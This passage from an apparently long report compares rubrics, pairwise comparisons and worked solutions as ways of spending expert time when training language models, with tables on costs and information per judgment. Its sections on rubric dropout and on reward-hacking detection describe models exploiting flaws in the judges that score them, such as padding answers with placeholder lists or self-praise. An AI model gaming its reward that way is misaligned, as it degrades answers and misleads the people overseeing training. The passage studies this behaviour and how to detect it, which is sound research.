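| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitating a strong model's answers | 25.8% | 0.300 |
| First rubric | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Rubric refined on one pair of good answers | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Rubric refined on one pair of excellent answers | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Rubric refined on four varied pairs of excellent answers | 34.4% | 0.351 |

GPT-4.1 also picked the winning replies, so the second column partly measures how well the model learnt GPT-4.1's preferences. The HealthBench scores are based on physicians' criteria, though they still favour replies that cover more points. If the result holds for people, a physician improving a rubric should spend the time comparing two replies that both seem excellent and working out why one is better.

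### Noticing the decline

Some remedies leave the rubric itself unchanged. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) ignore a random part of each rubric at every training step, so that no trick is rewarded every time. When they trained with full rubrics, a stronger judge's score on difficult HealthBench questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising. Late in training, the answers were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists. Ignoring about half of the criteria raised the stronger judge's average late-training score by 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. But peak scores barely changed, so a developer who stopped training at the right moment would do almost as well without dropout. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the model's answers did worse than ordinary training, perhaps because the model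 was learning to game those criteria.

To stop training at the right moment, a developer has to notice the peak, and Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal for it that doesn't require a stronger judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric visible, then compared the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the model learns what the rubric asks for. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. Because the panel applied the same rubric, this signal can show that the model has begun to exploit the judge, but not that the rubric is incomplete.

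To test ways of detecting reward hacking, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave judges a known weakness, such as a bonus for self-praise, and recorded when the model began to exploit it. Models did so in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. They found a weakness sooner when the behaviour it rewarded already tended to appear in good answers. An AI agent that compared early and late answers in the training logs detected all six cases and dated their start to within 20 steps on average. Monitors that examined each step in isolation missed three. Each run had only one planted weakness, whereas real judges have many at once.

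### How the other formats fail

Training a model against a reward model built from pairwise comparisons produces the same rise and fall in quality. Leo Gao and colleagues showed in 2023 that the reward model's score keeps climbing after true quality has peaked. The usual remedy is to collect new comparisons of the model's latest answers, which is slow and expensive. A rubric's faults are easier to fix because a physician can read the criterion that went wrong and rewrite it. A grader's accuracy is also a poor guide to how well it will train a model. *Checking the Checkers* cites a checklist judge that was less accurate than specialised reward models on a standard test but trained better models.

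A model trained by imitation doesn't optimize a score, so it fails in other ways. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also trained Qwen3-4B on worked answers written by another model, each the best of six by rubric score. This raised its appropriateness from 54.1 to 66.3, while training with the weighted sum had cut it to 26.0. Its coverage was about as high as with protocol-level rubrics. But imitation lowered its accuracy on medical exam questions by 5.7 points, and a larger version of the model lost 12 points on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, where reinforcement learning with rubrics had gained about 7.

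## What an hour of expert time yields in each format

Worked solutions, rubrics and comparisons fail in different ways during training and take different amounts of expert time. A developer who pays by the hour can measure what each hour yields as information about which answer is better, as improvement in the trained model, or as the number of later answers the expert's work can help score. These measures can rank the formats differently.

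### Information in one judgment

Information theory measures information in bits. One bit settles a question that has two equally likely answers, so a choice between A and B can carry at most one bit about which is better. It carries less if the expert sometimes chooses wrongly. For an expert who picks the better answer with probability *p*, each choice carries

1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

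H is the binary entropy, the uncertainty that remains after the choice. An expert who is always right leaves no uncertainty, so the choice carries one bit. A random guess carries no information, and a choice by an expert who is right 75% of the time carries only 0.19 bits.

JudgmentBench supplies figures for this calculation, because its researchers knew the intended order of the legal answers and timed the lawyers in both formats:

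| | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs in the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Bits per judgment | 0.084 | 0.005 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |
| Judgments per hour | 31 | 13 |
| Bits per hour | 2.6 | 0.065 |

An hour of comparing yields about 40 times as much information as an hour of scoring, because comparing is 2.5 times as fast and each judgment carries 16 times as much information. The factor of 16 comes from accuracy. The lawyers beat chance by 16.9 percentage points when comparing and by 4.2 when scoring, a fourfold difference, and when accuracy is near 50%, information grows with the square of that margin.

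Even so, a developer needs at least 12 comparisons, or about 23 minutes of a lawyer's time, to collect one bit of information.

In the table, each pair takes one rubric score because each lawyer scored three answers per task, and three scores are enough to rank the answers within all three pairs. With only two answers per task, each pair would take two scores, and the hourly figure for rubrics would halve.

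A worked solution doesn't fit this measure well because the expert doesn't judge any answers. A developer could treat the expert's answer and the model's as a comparison by assuming the expert's is better, but that has become risky. On GDPval, professionals judged GPT-5.5's work to be at least as good as another professional's in 84.9% of comparisons.

### Limits of the calculation

The calculation uses only the order of the rubric totals. It leaves out the verdicts on each criterion and the size of the gap between two totals, although a lead of ten points is probably more reliable than a lead of one.

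Length also inflates the result for comparisons. When Yang and colleagues reversed which answer was longer, they estimated from their model that lawyers would choose the better of two equally long answers 57.0% of the time. That lowers the information to 0.014 bits per comparison, or 0.44 bits per hour at the same speed. Comparisons would still yield about seven times as much as rubric scores, but this estimate is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 57.0% runs from 50.7% to 63.2%, which corresponds to 0.004 to 1.6 bits per hour, and the lower end is below the figure for rubrics. Rubric scores may also depend on length, but the follow-up didn't test this.

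Ties affect only the rubric scores. JudgmentBench counts a tie as half right, like a coin toss, but a tie also shows the developer that the rubric can't separate the two answers. If 30% of pairs had tied, the rubric would have ordered the other pairs correctly 56% of the time, and the average information would have risen from 0.005 to 0.007 bits. This correction is small compared with the gap between the formats.

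Averaging the lawyers' accuracy hides information. If half of them were guessing and the other half were right 83.8% of the time, the average would still be 66.9%. A developer who could tell the two groups apart would get an average of 0.18 bits per comparison, more than twice the figure in the table. This is a reason to record who made each choice.

The median times have the opposite effect, because they make the lawyers look faster than they were. The timed judgments took 242 hours, an average of 4.8 minutes each, while the two medians average 3.3 minutes. A few slow judgments raise the mean, and a developer has to pay for those too, so both hourly yields are probably too high. The total doesn't show how many of the slow judgments were in each format.

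### Hours and pay

Other kinds of expert work take far longer than JudgmentBench's comparisons. The costs below use $86 an hour, the average pay that Mercor's website stated in January 2026:

| Work | Time | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparing two legal answers (JudgmentBench) | 1.92 minutes | $2.75 |
| Scoring one legal answer with a rubric (JudgmentBench) | 4.73 minutes | $6.80 |
| Comparing two research plans (Goel and colleagues) | 45 minutes | $65 |
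| Comparing two pieces of professional work (GDPval) | over an hour | over $86 |
| Producing a piece of professional work (GDPval) | about 7 hours | about $600 |

An expert who spends an hour on one comparison provides at most one bit of information, however careful they are. JudgmentBench's lawyers provided more information per hour with quick choices, even though a third of those choices were wrong. But many quick choices can share a mistake, such as a preference for length, which collecting more of them won't remove. An hour-long comparison may be worth paying for if it lets the expert check facts that a quick reader would miss.

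Most projects also pay more than one expert per item. Goel and colleagues had three experts compare each pair of plans, which comes to two and a quarter hours of expert time per pair, or about $194 at Mercor's average hourly rate. PRBench used several experts for each rubric.

Pay varies widely by field. In *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills.’*, Angelo (2026) found Mercor listings that ranged from $10 an hour for bilingual speakers to $150 for finance experts. Mercor also claimed to pay experts about $2 million a day, which would cover about 23,000 hours at $86 an hour. In October 2026, PYMNTS cited a Bloomberg report that listed advertised rates of $400 for civil rights attorneys, $170 for specialists in condensed matter physics, and up to $120 for software engineers. Advertised rates can exceed what most people earn, and developers also pay the recruiter's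 share.

In JudgmentBench, Yang and colleagues valued the same work at $1,000 an hour for lawyers at large firms and $125 an hour for lawyers recruited by Snorkel AI. The total came to about $48,500, or $16 per judgment. This is an estimate of what the time was worth, since the firms' lawyers worked without pay.

Some projects collect several formats in one task. beSpacific's *Laid-off lawyers, history PhDs, scientists now part of a miserable gig economy* quotes a report by The Verge and New York Magazine about a writer who answered an advertisement for copywriting work starting at $45 an hour. According to that report, people on her project wrote a prompt, an ideal response and a detailed checklist of what made the response ideal, and each task took several hours. Writing the response already requires the expert to think through the case, so the checklist probably takes less time than it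 would on its own.

### When a rubric repays its cost

The figures for rubric scoring are based on a lawyer marking every answer. In training, a model marks the answers, and the expert spends their time writing the rubric. The model can then use the rubric to score any number of new answers to the same question, whereas a comparison covers only one pair unless a reward model generalizes from it to other pairs.

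Suppose an expert spends an hour writing a rubric for one question and a colleague spends half an hour reviewing it. In the same 90 minutes, they could make 47 comparisons at JudgmentBench's pace, worth a total of 3.9 bits. The rubric breaks even when the judge has used it to order enough pairs to provide the same amount. If the model in training writes 16 answers each time the question comes up, they form eight separate pairs:

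| Pairs the judge orders correctly | Bits per pair | Pairs needed | Times the question must come up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 54.2% | 0.005 | 773 | 97 |
| 60% | 0.029 | 136 | 17 |
| 66.9% | 0.084 | 47 | 6 |
| 75% | 0.189 | 21 | 3 |

The break-even point depends mostly on the judge's accuracy. A rubric that lets the judge order three-quarters of pairs correctly breaks even almost immediately. If the judge were as accurate as JudgmentBench's lawyers, the question would have to come up 97 times for the rubric to break even, and many training runs don't repeat questions that often. GPT-5.4 ordered only 42.7% of JudgmentBench's pairs correctly with the rubrics, so using it as the judge would push training in the wrong direction no matter how many answers it scored.

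The example favors rubrics by adding up the bits as if the judge's mistakes were independent, even though all the verdicts come from the same rubric. If the rubric for the feverish baby doesn't say where the instruction should appear, the judge will overlook a badly placed instruction in every pair.

The example is also unfair to comparisons, because no developer would use 47 of them on one question. They would spread them over many questions and train a reward model, which can also score any number of new answers. One comparison for each of 10,000 questions would take 320 hours and cost about $27,500 at Mercor's average. Rubrics for the same questions, at 90 minutes each, would take 15,000 hours and cost about $1.3 million. Whether the rubrics are worth nearly 50 times the cost depends on how well the reward model judges answers to questions it hasn't seen, which JudgmentBench didn't test.

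A general rubric removes the need to write one for each question. Bansal and colleagues derived their rubric for search queries from about 100 examples graded by experts, then trained on 79,000 questions with eight rewrites each. The judge applied the experts' criteria to roughly 630,000 rewrites, or more than 6,000 for each graded example. This worked because the qualities of a good query are much the same for every question. In medicine, where a good answer depends more on the case, Gunjal and colleagues got better results with criteria written for each question than with general ones.

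A worked solution can also be turned into a rubric. In the same study, training with rubrics that a model wrote from expert answers worked about as well as training with physicians' rubrics. A developer who pays for an answer can therefore first train a model to imitate it and later turn it into a rubric, needing more expert time only to check the rubric.

### How rubrics go stale

The value of reuse declines as the model improves, because a criterion that every answer meets no longer shows which answer is better. Bansal and colleagues give a formula for the chance that all *G* answers to a question receive the same yes-or-no verdict, when each has a probability *p* of passing:

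p^G + (1 − p)^G

They use it to explain why a model learns little from questions it nearly always fails. The formula is symmetrical, so it applies equally to a criterion that the model nearly always meets. With eight answers, the chances are:

| Probability that an answer meets the criterion | Chance that all eight get the same verdict |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 95% | 66% |
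| 99% | 92% |

Early in training, half of a model's replies might tell the parent of a feverish baby to seek medical care that night. A rubric criterion that checks for this instruction then separates good replies from bad ones almost every time the question comes up. Once 99% of replies include the instruction, the criterion usually makes no difference, although it still helps keep the model from leaving the instruction out again.

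A rubric with many criteria stays useful longer, since the total can vary even when most criteria don't. In the search experiment, a pass-or-fail reward gave different scores to the rewrites in only 6.5% of groups, compared with 44% for a reward that combined the rubric with a graded measure of the search results. Even with the combined reward, more than half of the groups provided nothing to learn from.

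The criteria that remain can also gain too much influence. GRPO divides the gap between each answer's reward and the group's average by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so an answer that scores higher than seven tied ones gets an advantage of √7, about 2.6, whether it leads them by half a point or fifty. Late in training, a judge's mistake on a minor criterion can therefore change the model as much as a medically serious difference between answers did at the start. Some versions of GRPO leave out this division.

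To restore a rubric's value, an expert has to find what distinguishes the model's current answers from each other. This takes more expert time, though revising a rubric is probably quicker than writing one from scratch.

Comparisons also lose value when both answers are good, because new ones are harder to make. For the 300 pairs in JudgmentBench's length experiment, lawyers had originally preferred the "excellent" answer to the "intermediate" one 74.4% of the time, but to the "good" one only 64.2% of the time. The first kind of comparison yields 0.18 bits of information and the second yields 0.06. An hour of comparing therefore yields less information as the answers get closer in quality, unless the expert slows down and becomes more accurate.

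Imitating a worked solution likewise stops helping once the model can write a better answer, as in the HuatuoGPT-3 experiments.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Bits and reuse matter to a developer only if they lead to a better model. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) measured this directly for demonstrations and comparisons in *Balancing the Budget*. They carried out more than 1,000 training runs on four tasks: summarising posts, answering helpfully, following precise instructions and solving school mathematics problems. Each run used between 100 and 20,000 examples, of which all, three-quarters, half, a quarter or none were demonstrations. The rest were comparisons, which the models learnt from by direct preference optimisation.

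With fewer than 1,000 examples, demonstrations alone worked best. Above that, the share of comparisons in the best mixtures grew with the number of examples. On three of the tasks, 5,000 examples did as well as 20,000 when a quarter of the smaller set and three-quarters of the larger set were demonstrations. A poor split between demonstrations and comparisons could therefore waste most of the budget.

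Training on comparisons alone worked badly, especially in mathematics. The models had not been trained to follow instructions and often gave an answer without any working. Direct preference optimisation penalises large departures from the starting model, so it was slow to teach them to work step by step. Spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations before the comparisons fixed this and raised scores by 15% to 20% on tests such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But in mathematics the best mixture was only modestly better than demonstrations alone.

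Raghavendra and colleagues then simulated price ratios between demonstrations and comparisons from 10:1 to 1:5. They found that, after some initial demonstrations, most of the money should usually go to comparisons. With GPT-4o, a demonstration cost them $0.0023 and a comparison $0.0011. Published figures for ordinary human annotators are also close together, at $0.50 to $1.00 for a demonstration and $0.67 for a comparison.

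A set of 1,000 demonstrations like those in GDPval, at seven hours each, would cost about $600,000 at Mercor's average rate, so many expert projects would fall in the range where demonstrations did best. But developers now usually start from models that already follow instructions and reason in steps, and may not need demonstrations for the purpose they served in these experiments.

A later study, *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026), suggests that the exact division matters less. Wang, Verma and colleagues tested the same four tasks on models of up to 14 billion parameters. On most tasks, divisions within 10% of the best result covered 55% to 75% of the possible range. This share generally grew for larger models and when demonstrations cost up to ten times as much as comparisons. The general pattern also held when the second stage used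 reinforcement learning with automatic checks or reward models instead of comparisons.

A 10% tolerance is generous, though. If the best division yields 80% accuracy on mathematics problems, one that yields 72% counts as nearly as good. A developer who has spent $1 million on experts may care about that difference.

Wang and colleagues propose testing five ways of dividing the budget between demonstrations and comparisons on the smallest model in a family, then choosing the middle of the range that performs within 5% or 10% of the best. In their experiments, the chosen division also stayed within that margin on larger models in 94% to 97% of cases. The method is economical when data is cheap, but human annotation costs thousands of times more than training on it. Testing everything from all demonstrations to all comparisons at full size requires a full budget's worth of each, which doubles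 the cost of expert data. A developer could test smaller amounts, but the results were erratic below 5,000 examples.

Neither study used data from professionals or included rubrics, and both trained and tested each model on the same kind of task. For rubrics, Yang and colleagues cite *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models for Aligning Language Models*, a 2025 study by Vijay Viswanathan and colleagues in which models trained with checklists followed instructions better than models trained with reward models based on comparisons. But language models wrote the checklists from the users' instructions, so the result doesn't show what an hour of expert time would add.

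### What a few graded answers can do

Experts can also spend their time improving the judge. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested how much a judge gains from seeing a few graded examples. They used 1,240 students' answers to four university chemistry questions, which people had marked against a total of 27 yes-or-no criteria. Given only the rubric, the judge (Gemini 3 Flash) matched the human verdict on 78.0% of 819 decisions. When it also saw five graded examples, it matched 80.7%.

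The five examples corrected 54 of the 819 verdicts and made 32 correct ones wrong, for a net gain of 22. Many of the verdicts concern the same students' answers, so the result is less certain than it would be with 819 independent verdicts. The gain is still large for so little marking. An older and much smaller model, fine-tuned on about 1,000 of the graded answers, had reached 86.8%. The five examples closed nearly a third of the gap to that score, although the two judges were different models.

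At JudgmentBench's pace, an expert might take half an hour to mark five more answers, and the judge can use these examples every time it applies the rubric. The examples help the judge interpret the existing criteria as the expert does, but they don't help it identify missing criteria.
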